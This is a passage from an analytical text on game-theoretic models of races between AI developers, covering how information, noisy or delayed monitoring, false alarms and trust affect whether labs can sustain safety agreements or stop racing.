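Information about progress can make developers less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the technical report behind the 2016 model mentioned earlier, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

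Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. Doing so is worth almost s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between them. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of at most

s = Δ/e

or 1 if that is smaller. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If it didn't know how close its rival was, it might be more careful.

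The report's formulas give the following risks for two teams. Capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the upper limit, and a higher limit makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

| Upper limit on capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

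In the first case, every increase in knowledge raises the risk. In the second, teams are safer knowing both capabilities than only their own. So the report's abstract overstates the result when it says that danger increases the more teams know about each other. The report's discussion section acknowledges the exception.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to the model, so the team with the lower score can still win. Revealing capabilities then makes the race safer when rivals are far apart, because they learn that cutting corners won't change the result, but more dangerous when they are close, because they learn that it might. The safety benefit is larger unless small leads are decisive. In the paper's main example, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at the point where a lead of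 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. Teams that don't know even their own capability are never more dangerous than teams that do, but developers can hardly choose not to know it.

This suggests that openness about capabilities is safer early in a race, when luck matters more, than near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production in 1957, and the United States built up its own forces because it believed it was behind. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In space, by contrast, the Soviets publicly proved their progress by launching Sputnik, and the United States rushed to catch up.

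These cases fit the model but don't test it, because there is only one case for each combination of gap and information. The missile case is also partly about a false claim that the other side couldn't check, which is a different problem from secrecy.

More fundamentally, teams in these models choose their safety once, so they can't use what they learn to enforce an agreement. Suppose two equally capable teams with an enmity of 1 ran the same race in every round. Knowing they were equally matched, each would cut its safety to zero and get nothing. If both stayed fully safe, each would get 0.5 on average, but a team that cut its safety very slightly would win and get almost 1. Grim trigger could keep both fully safe if δ were at least 0.5, as long as each could see the other's safety level and no disaster or victory ended the series.

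Knowing a rival's capability is therefore different from knowing how it has behaved. Developers need information about behaviour to respond to cheating, which is why hidden progress made pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. From information about capability alone, developers may learn only how much they could gain by cutting corners. One disclosure often reveals both. A report on a training run may prove that a developer kept to the agreed speed and also reveal that it is only a month behind.

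### When sharing speeds up deployment

Sharing that benefits both developers may still harm everyone else. The gift model counts only the developers' payoffs, and shared know-how may lead to a dangerous system sooner. Kapelko (2026) makes this point in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, using Tan's framework. When two labs pool computing power, data and designs, they reach deployment sooner, which leaves less time for safety research.

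For example, suppose each lab's AGI project grows in value by 10% a year and a deal raises that value by another 10%. The deal brings deployment forward by about a year. If eight years of safety research would give an 80% chance that the system is safe, seven years would give about 75%. If a disaster would cause damage of 200, the expected damage rises from about 40 to 49. Both labs may still like the deal, because most of the damage could fall on other people.

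Kapelko proposes a regulator that arranges these deals, charges the labs for the added damage and spends the money on safety research. With the numbers above, the fee formula gives about 16, nearly twice the added damage of 9. The formula treats the pair's combined gain as if one lab received all of it, although the labs split it equally.

Labs that have met through the regulator could avoid the fee by making their next deal privately. Kapelko addresses this with a repeated game in which the regulator excludes labs it catches. If each lab gains 12 from a deal and pays 8 toward the fee, it saves 8 once by going around the regulator and then loses a net gain of 4 in every later round. The threat of exclusion therefore deters private deals when δ is above 2/3. But the calculation assumes excluded labs lose all future deals. Two labs that can keep dealing with each other directly lose much less,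 and with only a few labs in the industry, they may not need many other partners.

The fee also has to fund research that improves safety without speeding up AI. In Kapelko's model, if too much of the funded work also advances capabilities, no number of deals lets safety catch up before the leading lab is ready to deploy. In the more exact version of the model, if any of the funded work advances capabilities, adding deals eventually backfires, because capabilities speed up in proportion to the funding while the time needed for safety falls only with the square root of the funding.

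## Noisy public signals and false alarms

Most of the threats described so far depend on everyone seeing a breach when it happens. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyzed what changes when the evidence is public but can mislead. In their model, cartel members agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls when a member overproduces but also when demand happens to be weak.

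The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, they restrict output. When it falls below, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again. Overproducing earns a firm more now but makes such a price war more likely. With a suitable trigger and duration, no firm finds overproducing worthwhile, but weak demand still sometimes sets off a price war.

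The firms know that nobody cheated, because each can work out that complying was in its rivals' interest. They therefore attribute a low price to weak demand. They still start the price war because competing is each firm's best response when the others compete. If they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and the agreement would collapse.

In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger, so the firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average before a price war, which lasts ten weeks. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Economists had often taken recurring price wars as evidence that a cartel was failing, but in this model price wars sustain it. Similarly, a burst of racing after a suspicious result wouldn't prove that an agreement between AI developers had failed.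 However, Green and Porter restrict their model to industries that are stable over time, unlike AI.

### An alarm that can be wrong

The linear capability game gives a simple example. If mutual racing counts as 0 and mutual restraint as 1, its payoffs are:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A developer gains 1 by cheating and loses 1 in each later round of mutual racing. These payoffs are averages, and a developer's actual earnings vary too much for it to infer its rival's choice from them. Both developers instead rely on a public alarm, which sounds with probability q if one of them raced and with probability f if both paced.

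Under grim trigger, they pace until the first alarm and then race forever. Let V be the total value of this arrangement while it lasts. Each developer gets 1 now and, if no alarm sounds, V again from the next round:

V = 1 + δ(1 − f)V

which gives V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − f)). A developer that races once gets 2 + δ(1 − q)V. Pacing is at least as good when

δ(q − f)V ≥ 1

The left-hand side is the increase in the chance of an alarm multiplied by the present value of what an alarm destroys. Substituting for V gives

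δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f)

A perfect alarm has q = 1 and f = 0, so the condition is the familiar δ ≥ 1/2. An alarm that detects 80% of breaches and sounds wrongly in 5% of rounds raises the critical value of δ only to 0.59. If auditors instead inspect only one round in ten, catch 80% of breaches in the rounds they inspect, and never accuse an innocent developer, then q is 0.08, f is 0, and the critical value is 0.93.

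The audits therefore require much more patience, but developers who are patient enough keep all the gains from cooperation, because nobody cheats and no audit sets off a punishment. With the noisy alarm, cooperation is easier to start, but a false alarm eventually ends it. If q is no more than twice f, grim trigger fails however patient the developers are.

### The cost of severe punishment

With a 5% false alarm rate, cooperation under grim trigger lasts 20 rounds on average. At δ = 0.9, each developer gets 69% of what it would get if both paced forever. This share falls to 51% at δ = 0.95 and 17% at δ = 0.99, because more patient developers care more about the rounds of racing after the alarm.

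A temporary punishment wastes less. If developers race for two rounds after an alarm and then go back to pacing,

V = 1 + δ(1 − f)V + δf × δ²V

which makes V about 9.21 at δ = 0.9, or 92% of the maximum of 10. The table compares punishments of different lengths. Cheating gains a developer 1, so a punishment deters only if the expected loss is at least 1.

| Length of punishment | Expected loss from cheating | Deters? | Share of gains kept |
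|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.65 | No | – |
| Two rounds | 1.18 | Yes | 92% |
| Five rounds | 2.33 | Yes | 84% |
| Forever | 4.66 | Yes | 69% |

A one-round punishment is too short to deter cheating at any discount factor. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm by 75 percentage points, and an alarm takes away one round's gain. A cheater therefore gains 1 now, while the expected later loss is at most 0.75.

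Developers could also continue the punishment until a period passes without an alarm. *Repeated Games II* (Levin 2006) describes an equilibrium of this kind, in which players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. If the alarm sounds 96% of the time when both developers race, this strategy works for δ between about 0.60 and 0.93, and keeps 75% of the gains at δ = 0.9. Above 0.93, the developers are too patient to carry out the punishment. If one of them paces while the other races, the chance of no alarm rises from 4% to 20%, so a very patient developer would accept a loss now to restore cooperation sooner.

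### Treating future payoffs as rewards

Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, developed a general way to find what players can sustain without checking one strategy after another. It splits the value of an agreement into this round's payoff and a continuation value, the value of everything from the next round on, which depends on the signal. With values written as averages per round,

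value today = (1 − δ) × this round's payoff + δ × expected continuation value

Under grim trigger at δ = 0.9, the continuation value is 0.69 if there is no alarm and 0 if there is one. Today's value is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.69, which is again 0.69. The difference between the two continuation values has to be big enough to make racing unattractive.

The developers can't promise each other arbitrary rewards, as an employer could, because each continuation value must itself come from an equilibrium. Pearce and colleagues call a set of values self-generating if players can produce every value in it using only continuation values from the same set. Every value in such a set can be achieved in equilibrium. The set {0, 0.69} is self-generating, since racing forever produces 0 and the calculation above produces 0.69.

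The method also gives a procedure for finding the best equilibrium, which Levin explains for the case in which all players always have the same continuation value. The analyst starts with too wide a range of values, keeps only those that players could produce with continuation values from that range, and repeats the step with the narrower range. In the alarm example at δ = 0.9, the highest value falls from 1 to 0.993, then to 0.987, and settles at 0.933.

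A short calculation gives the same limit. Let L be the amount by which an alarm lowers the continuation value. To deter racing, δ(q − f)L must be at least 1 − δ. The value v of pacing satisfies

v = (1 − δ) + δ(v − fL)

and the smallest L that still deters gives

v = 1 − f/(q − f)

With q = 0.8 and f = 0.05, this is 14/15, or 93%. The limit doesn't depend on the discount factor, so greater patience can't raise it as long as an alarm punishes both developers equally.

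The two-round punishment comes close to it. A public lottery could reach it exactly by making the developers race forever after about 16% of alarms and ignore the rest. This lottery uses only the best and worst continuation values, which Pearce and colleagues call the "bang-bang" property. They prove that under certain conditions the most efficient equilibria must have this property after every history. A 16% chance of permanent racing would be a worrying term in a real agreement, but in the example it lowers expected payoffs slightly less than two certain rounds of racing do.

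The formula also shows which improvements in monitoring are worth making. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leading government proposes how intensively to monitor, and the other accepts or refuses. In the alarm example, raising detection from 80% to 90% would raise the limit from 93.3% to 94.1%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 96.8%. The improvement in detection would lower the patience that grim trigger requires by slightly more than halving false alarms would. Developers who can already sustain an agreement should therefore care more about reducing false alarms.

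### Telling developers apart

False alarms do less harm if the penalty falls on one suspect and benefits the other developer, as in Naghizadeh and Liu's rating example. Suppose each developer has its own alarm, with the same error rates as before. If only A's alarm sounds, A paces in the next round while B races. If A's alarm then stays silent, both return to pacing. Otherwise, they repeat the penalty round. If both alarms sound after a normal round, the developers ignore them.

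At δ = 0.9, this arrangement is an equilibrium and keeps 96% of the gains, more than any shared punishment could. One round of penance is enough because A loses 2 in it, compared with 1 in a round of mutual racing. B gains 1, so their combined loss is only 1, compared with 2 under mutual racing. These payoffs don't include any risk of disaster. If racing is dangerous, the suspect should compensate its rival in another way, such as by handing over know-how.

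Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved a general version of this result in 1994. Their folk theorem applies to games with finitely many choices and public signals. If the signals are informative enough and payoffs can vary separately for each player, then sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs strictly inside the range that the ordinary folk theorem allows. Naghizadeh and Liu and Levin set out what "informative enough" means:

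1. Each of a player's choices must change the probabilities of the signals in its own way, so that the others can detect a deviation statistically.
2. For any two players, a deviation by one must affect those probabilities differently from a deviation by the other.

Formally, the second condition requires at least three possible signals when two developers have two choices each. A single alarm gives only two, sound and silence, and is equally likely to sound whichever developer raced. Two separate alarms give four possible results and satisfy both conditions. The alarms can be inaccurate, as long as racing changes the odds that they sound, because the theorem applies to developers who are as patient as the noise requires.

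The theorem guarantees payoffs as close to those of full cooperation as the developers like, but not equal to them. Levin explains that to average exactly 1, both developers would have to expect exactly 1 after every signal. The signals would then have no effect on their future payoffs, so either developer could race without losing anything. This argument requires that every signal can occur whatever the developers do, so it doesn't apply to auditors who never accuse the innocent. With such auditors, the developers can attach any punishment they like to a result that compliance never produces.

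### When faster rounds make cooperation harder

With perfect monitoring, shortening the rounds has the same effect as making the players more patient. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that the effects differ when monitoring is imperfect. Greater patience, modeled as a lower interest rate, always makes more cooperation possible. But if the interest rate is already low, shortening the rounds or reporting information sooner makes less cooperation possible.

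For example, suppose the evidence about the developers' behaviour in any month is weak, looking suspicious with probability 0.2 if both are pacing and 0.4 if one is racing. If they decide every month whether to punish, q is only twice f, so no shared punishment can sustain pacing.

Suppose the developers instead fix their speeds for a year and count the suspicious months at the end. Six or more suspicious months occur in 1.9% of years when both pace and in 33% of years when one races. An alarm based on this count can sustain pacing if the yearly discount factor is at least 0.77, and very patient developers can keep up to 94% of the gains. The monthly signals are the same as before, but the developers can now judge a year of them together instead of having to act on each weak signal separately.

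Fixing speeds for the year matters because a developer that could watch the count and change speed might cheat late in the year if the count was still low. If developers can change speed monthly but nobody sees the count until the year ends, the same test can still keep up to about 79% of the gains. However, waiting for the count lets a cheater benefit for longer before anyone responds.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, put a general limit on how far patience can make up for poor monitoring. In any Nash equilibrium,

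gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff]

with all three quantities averaged over the course of the game. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For an alarm that only sounds or stays silent, it is

(q − f)²/(f(1 − f))

Detectability is about 11.8 for the alarm with q = 0.8 and f = 0.05, but only 0.25 for one month of the weak evidence above. Halving the first alarm's false alarm rate would roughly double its detectability.

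The reasoning behind the bound resembles the bonus calculation. To deter cheating, future payoffs must vary with the signals, and if the signals depend only weakly on behaviour, those payoffs must vary a lot. They must also vary fairly soon, because players discount the future. But the range of possible payoffs in each round limits how much future payoffs can vary. The bound holds even if the signals are private, and even if a neutral mediator collects them all and advises each player what to do, so a better system for distributing the same evidence can't overcome it.

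Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the alarm example. Each player's action produces a separate signal, and both signals have the same fixed probability of being correct. At δ = 0.9, the players can't average more than 0.87 each if signals are right 60% of the time, or more than 0.5 each if signals are right 55% of the time.

How much cooperation players can sustain depends mainly on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ. When players observe a continuous stream of noisy data, shortening the rounds reduces both quantities in about the same proportion, so acting more often helps little. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse for public monitoring. If the ratio is high enough and no signal is too rare, patient players can sustain nearly all the payoffs covered by the folk theorem.

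With very short rounds, an average payoff of 0.9 each in the prisoner's dilemma requires a ratio of at least 2, but the construction guarantees it only when the ratio is about 340 or more. The bound is therefore more useful for ruling out agreements than for showing that one will work. It also assumes that every signal can occur after every choice, so it doesn't cover audits that never give false alarms.

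### False alarms among AI developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, agree to limit the computing power they use for training, but each can see only the models that the other releases. A then discovers a more efficient training method, and its next model is much better than B expected from a run within the limit. B can't tell whether A had a good idea or broke the agreement. If such discoveries happen once in 20 rounds, and a secret run over the limit produces a similar jump 80% of the time, B's signal has the same false-alarm and detection rates as the alarm in the example.

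In equilibrium, B would have to race even though it was sure that A had complied. It is hard to imagine a real company or government doing this, particularly if it thinks racing is dangerous. But if A expects B not to respond to the jump, the threat of a race no longer deters A from breaking the limit. In practice, B would probably have some doubt about whether A had complied. If B had put the chance of a breach at 10% before the jump, it should raise that estimate to 64% afterwards, so more than a third of such alarms would still be false.

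A could clear itself of suspicion by showing B the new method, but it would give up part of its lead. A would lose about 1.75 times its gain from a round of cooperation during the two-round punishment, so it should disclose any method whose secrecy is worth less than that. Disclosure lowers the false alarm rate only if a cheater can't do the same. A developer that kept an old insight in reserve could break the limit and present the insight as the explanation.

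Whether the alarm is false also depends on what the agreement limits. A's lucky jump would not breach a limit on computing power, but it would breach a limit on capability, and it may be just as dangerous as one from a larger training run. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, nobody would have to decide whether A had cheated, because firms respond only to current capabilities. Their model has no lucky jumps, but the profile specifies what firms do at any pair of capabilities, including one reached by luck.

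A compute limit monitored through released models becomes harder to enforce as algorithmic insights become more common. If insights came in one round in five, the critical discount factor for grim trigger would rise from 0.59 to 0.71, and developers using shared punishments could keep at most 67% of the gains. If they came in two rounds in five, an alarm would be only twice as likely after a breach as without one, and no shared punishment could sustain the limit.

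## Delayed detection, hidden models and trust

The alarms considered so far could be wrong, but they always arrived on time. In a plain repeated game, a delay in detection does limited harm because it has the same effect as making each round longer. If rivals learn of a defection after four rounds instead of one, the critical discount factor in the original prisoner's dilemma rises from 0.5 to 0.84. Sufficiently patient players can therefore sustain cooperation under any fixed lag. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the folk theorem to lags of random length, including cases in which news of some rounds never arrives.

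Unlike noisy news, late but accurate news gives developers no reason to retaliate against an innocent rival. Its disadvantage is that waiting longer doesn't improve it, whereas waiting does improve the noisy signals that Abreu and colleagues studied.

In a race, delayed detection also does lasting damage, because a developer that pulls ahead undetected keeps its lead after its rivals find out. The rivals can respond by racing, but they can't catch up if everyone is already developing at full speed.

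### A secret race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it. A firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them. Profits and the hazard depend only on deployed models. At the start, both firms have been pacing for some time, so their deployed models are exactly on the safety threshold.

A firm that begins to race in secret has no effect on the market for L units of time. Then its faster models start to appear, and its rival races too. The rival's response takes another L to reach the market, so the gap between their deployed models grows until 2L after the secret race began, then stays at (1 − g)L.

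Take the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and a constant hazard λ above the threshold. Profits before the first faster model appears are the same whether or not the firm cheats, so the comparison can start at that point. While the rival's deployed models are still pacing, the cheater's profit grows at the rate α − βg = 1.5. If the rival never found out, the secret race would be worth

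1/(r − 1.5 + λ) = 1/(1.5 + λ)

With no lag, the rival would respond at once and the race would be worth 1/(2 + λ), as before. With a lag of L, the value lies between the two:

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)]

Pacing is worth 0.400, so it survives as long as B(L) is no higher than that. At a hazard of 0.9, the longest workable lag L* solves

0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L) = 0.4

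which gives L* ≈ 0.61.

| Hazard | Value of pacing | Race that the rival answers at once | Race that the rival never discovers | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | Any |

The cutoffs are the same as in the game with immediate observation. Below (1 − g)(α − β) (0.5 here), pacing is impossible at any lag, since a firm would race even if its rival saw it immediately. At or above (1 − g)α (1 here), pacing is possible at every lag, because the danger of running ahead outweighs the extra profit even if nobody would ever find out. Detection matters only between the cutoffs, and it has to be much faster near the lower one.

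Fudenberg and Koh's result for the middle range requires the hazard to stay below the upper cutoff however far the frontier gets from the threshold. If the hazard starts below this cutoff and later exceeds it, a lag L still rules out pacing when B(L) is above the value of pacing, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that a shorter lag makes pacing sustainable.

This limit on the hazard also keeps the threat to race credible, as in the game with immediate observation. A firm that discovers a secret race prefers to race too, whatever it believes about its rival's undeployed models.

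### How long is too long?

At the earlier scale of 30 years per unit of time, a lag of 0.61 is about 18 years and a lag of 0.09 is about two years and eight months. Developers keep models to themselves for much less time than that. Hidden models may still matter more than this comparison suggests, because the example assumes slow growth and moderate rivalry. In it, a firm racing alone for a year would raise its profit by only about 7%.

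Suppose instead that a year of racing alone multiplied a firm's profit by about seven and cut its rival's to about a seventh. With time in years, this roughly matches α = 2, β = 1.95, r = 0.1, g = 1/2 and a hazard of 5% a year. Joint pacing is then worth 13.3, while a race that the rival sees and answers at once is worth 10, so pacing works if firms detect racing immediately. It still works if detection takes up to about 0.30 years, or three and a half months, but a firm that could hide its progress for six months would race.

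The results also depend on the assumption that danger begins only at deployment. If the hazard depended on internal models, firms would have to keep those models on the threshold, and a secret racer would face the hazard for a full lag before earning anything extra. Hiding models would therefore be less tempting. In the original example, the secret race would be worth less than pacing at hazards of 0.6 and 0.9, whatever the lag.

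On the other hand, unreleased models may be useful before deployment. In this game they earn nothing, and they can't speed up research because full speed is fixed. If a developer can use a hidden model to build the next one, its lead may keep growing after discovery, as in the earlier example of compounding capability. Pacing would then require a shorter detection lag than the formula gives.

### Stopping for good

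Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Racing to Ruin*, studies two developers that are already racing and must decide when to stop. Both advance at full speed from the start, and stopping is permanent. The hazard depends on how far the frontier has advanced and ends when the last developer stops, but both keep earning profits from what they have built.

When firms observe each other immediately, the final frontier lies between a floor and a ceiling in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. If a firm's rival has stopped at the same level of capability, going a little further raises the firm's profits by some proportion but adds to the risk of losing them all. The ceiling is the first level at which the added risk is at least as large as the proportional gain. The floor comes from the same comparison for a firm whose rival never started.

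At the ceiling, a firm prefers to stop developing if the other has already stopped. So if both are still developing, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. Neither firm therefore develops past the ceiling.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market. A firm's potential revenue grows at the rate 0.3 as its capability advances. Moving ahead of an equally capable rival also raises its market share at the proportional rate 0.5, for a total gain of 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at the rate 0.4. The ceiling is where the hazard reaches 0.8:

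ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4 ≈ 3.47

The floor in this example is about 1.91. If one firm is designated to stop first and chooses its date knowing how the other will respond, both stop at the ceiling.

The chance of a disaster before the firms stop at 3.47 is about 78%. If they could commit to a common stopping point, they would choose about 1.01, where that chance is 22%. When both advance together, their market shares don't change, so each gains only 0.3 from going further, and the hazard reaches 0.3 well before the frontier reaches 3.47. But if one firm stopped alone at 1.01, its rival would continue and take some of its market, and the firm that stopped would have no way to retaliate.

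If firms can restart, the ceiling of 3.47 no longer holds. The threat of resuming could support an earlier stop, but rivals could also use it to keep each other racing past 3.47.

The ceiling also depends on danger ending when development does. Suppose instead that the hazard remains at its highest level after everyone stops. A firm that stops then avoids only a further increase in risk, and the condition for stopping becomes

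proportional gain in profit ≤ increase in hazard/(r + hazard)

In the market-share example, with r = 0.1, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.4, while the gain for tied firms stays at 0.8, so the formula gives no ceiling. More generally, adding the same amount to the hazard at every level makes firms less willing to stop, because they have less of a future to protect.

### Restraint that nobody sees

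In the second part of *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can stop racing without its rival immediately knowing, whereas the secret race hid a firm that was speeding up. The rival receives proof of the stop after a random lag, which averages 1/ω because the proof arrives at rate ω. The proof shows that the firm has stopped but not when. Until it arrives, the rival can't tell whether the firm has stopped or is still racing.

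Suppose profits are exponential again, with α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, and the hazard is λ = 1 for as long as anyone is developing. A firm that knows its rival has stopped wants to stop too, because λ exceeds α. The payoffs, per unit of current profit, are:

- If both stop now, each gets 1/r = 10.
- If both race until disaster, each gets 1/(r + λ − α + β) ≈ 1.18.
- If one stops and the other never does, the one that stopped gets 1/(r + λ + β) ≈ 0.74.

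The firm that stops first gets something between 0.74 and 10. Until the news arrives, it loses business to its rival and still faces the hazard. Once it arrives, the rival stops and the danger ends. The expected value of stopping first is

0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35)

where 9.26 is the difference between a joint stop and a stop that never gets a response. This equals the value of racing when

ω = rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15

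If news travels more slowly than this, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster. Neither wants to stop first, because disaster will probably come before the other firm notices. Equilibria in which both stop still exist, but nothing in the model makes firms choose them. Above 1/15, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

If r = 0.1 is a yearly rate, an average lag of 15 units is 15 years. Firms can tolerate such a long lag because a joint stop in this example is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of a timely response justifies stopping first. A lower hazard requires faster news, but λ has to exceed α in this example, so the threshold is always below rα/β, which is 0.2 here, or an average lag of five years. Slow news alone would therefore rarely explain an endless race between firms that are sure of each other's response.

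Even when news travels fast, firms don't stop racing at once, because each would rather stop second and keep a small lead. When ω is large, stopping second is worth about 7.5/ω more than stopping first, while each unit of time in which both race lowers a firm's payoff by about 7.5. At ω = 10, the advantage of stopping second is about 0.75, so a firm that holds out for more than about 0.1 units of time loses more than it could gain. Faster news shrinks this advantage, so one of the firms stops sooner.

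Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for many other profit functions. The frontier passes the ceiling by an average amount that shrinks in proportion to the lag. But the general theorem is much less exact. For the numbers above, it applies only when ω exceeds about 18, which is 275 times the true threshold.

### Doubting that a rival will stop

So far, each firm has been sure that the other would stop on seeing proof. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm is of this type with probability p, and is otherwise a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it learns. The crazy type could also represent a developer that is convinced its systems are safe, or one whose government won't let it stop. Trust is the odds that a rival is the type that would stop, p/(1 − p).

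Firms can coordinate either by both stopping on an agreed date or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. Both ways are risky if a firm doubts that its rival will stop. Against a rival that never stops, a firm's payoff is 0.74 if it stops and 1.18 if it races, so stopping lowers its payoff by 0.44.

If the firms have agreed on a date, each is tempted to keep racing and stop only when it has proof that the other stopped. Against a rival that did stop, this plan is worth

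(r + ω)/[r(ω + r + λ − α)]

At ω = 0.3 that is 4.44, so waiting for proof loses 5.56 compared with stopping on the agreed date. If the odds are 0.09, the weighted loss is 0.09 × 5.56 = 0.50. This is more than the 0.44 that waiting saves if the rival never stops, so the firm stops on the agreed date. At ω = 0.5, proof arrives sooner and the loss falls to 4.55. The weighted loss is then 0.41, below 0.44, so the firm waits. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops.

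The comparison is reversed for a developer deciding whether to stop first. If its rival is able to stop, stopping first is worth 2.07 more than endless racing at ω = 0.5 and 5.09 more at ω = 2. Multiplied by the odds of 0.09 that the rival is able to stop, these gains become 0.19 and 0.46, so they exceed the 0.44 at stake only at ω = 2.

| Detection rate ω | Average lag | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | Outcome at odds of 0.09 |
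|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.078 | 0.349 | Firms may stop together or race until disaster |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.096 | 0.211 | Firms race until disaster |
| 1 | 1 | 0.139 | 0.124 | Firms race until disaster |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.227 | 0.086 | One firm may stop and the other follow |

At odds of 0.09, firms can no longer stop together once the detection rate ω rises above about 0.43, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only above about 1.79. Between those rates, firms can't coordinate in either way.

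As long as stopping together takes less trust than stopping first, there are three zones. With low trust, firms that could stop race until disaster in every equilibrium. With medium trust, they can stop together immediately, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium because neither will go first. With high trust, stopping first pays if the rival is likely enough to be waiting for proof, so it can't be an equilibrium for both to race forever for certain. The probability that two firms able to stop nevertheless never do is then at most

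(odds needed to stop first/actual odds)²

At ω = 0.5 and even odds, this is about 4%. At ω = 2 and odds of 0.09, it is about 90%, so the guarantee can be very weak just inside the high zone. Once ω exceeds about 0.91, stopping first requires less trust than stopping together, and the medium zone disappears.

Even immediate detection can't make up for very low trust, because a firm still won't stop first unless the odds are at least about 0.049. Very slow detection doesn't make stopping together any easier. Below ω = 0.25, the required odds stay at about 0.074, and the best way to break the agreement is to delay a little rather than wait indefinitely for proof.

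### How much trust is at stake

Odds of 0.09 mean that a firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being able to stop. If the firms' beliefs are right, the chance that both can stop is less than 1%. In every other case, at least one continues until disaster, however fast detection is. The example shows that transparency can have opposite effects at different detection speeds, but it does so in a case where disaster is almost certain anyway. Odds of 1 are much better for coordination but still leave a 75% chance that at least one firm never stops.

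The effect can also occur at higher levels of trust. Lowering the hazard alone from 1 to 0.55 makes racing less dangerous, so firms need more trust before they will stop. At odds of 1.2, or a 55% chance that a rival can stop, firms can no longer stop together near ω = 0.28 (an average lag of 3.5 units), and stopping first becomes worthwhile near ω = 0.36 (2.8 units). The harmful range between these rates is narrow, and a modest further improvement in detection gets firms past it.

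The published numbers also violate one of Fudenberg and Koh's stated conditions, r > α − β, because r is 0.1 and α − β is 0.25. This doesn't affect the calculations, because the condition ensures that the value of endless joint racing is finite even without a hazard, and here the hazard already keeps it finite.

In the model, a rival's type is fixed, and a developer can learn about it only from proof that the rival has stopped. Real developers might learn sooner, for example from how a rival has behaved in smaller matters. At ω = 0.5, raising the odds from 0.09 to 0.25 would make stopping first worthwhile. If the odds stayed at 0.09, the average lag in news would have to fall from 2 units to about 0.56.

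### What inspectors would have to report

The case for inspecting unreleased models is straightforward when firms are already pacing. Fudenberg and Koh note that evaluators working inside a developer could shorten or remove the lag before rivals learn of its progress. In their game, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. Between the two cutoffs, it can make pacing possible, but firms that would race even with no lag will still race.

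Inspectors can help firms that are already racing only if they can prove that a firm has stopped. A firm that stops benefits if its rival gets this proof quickly, so it has a reason to let inspectors in. Before it stops, however, it might prefer that inspectors watch its rival more closely. The results on trust also suggest that moderately faster inspection could make firms less willing to stop on a common date, since each could wait for the inspectors' report on the other. Stopping both firms at the same moment would remove that option, but in the model neither firm can commit to doing so.

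Both models assume that reports are never wrong, so each firm in the pacing game eventually learns exactly how capable its rival was, and proof of a stop in the stopping game may be late but is never false. Adding false alarms to the pacing game makes the lag more damaging. Suppose false alarms occur once per unit of time on average, and both firms see them and respond by racing forever. At a hazard of 0.9, the value of pacing falls from 0.400 to 0.384, and the longest workable lag falls from 0.61 to about 0.44. An inspection system that reported sooner by accepting more mistakes might therefore be no improvement.

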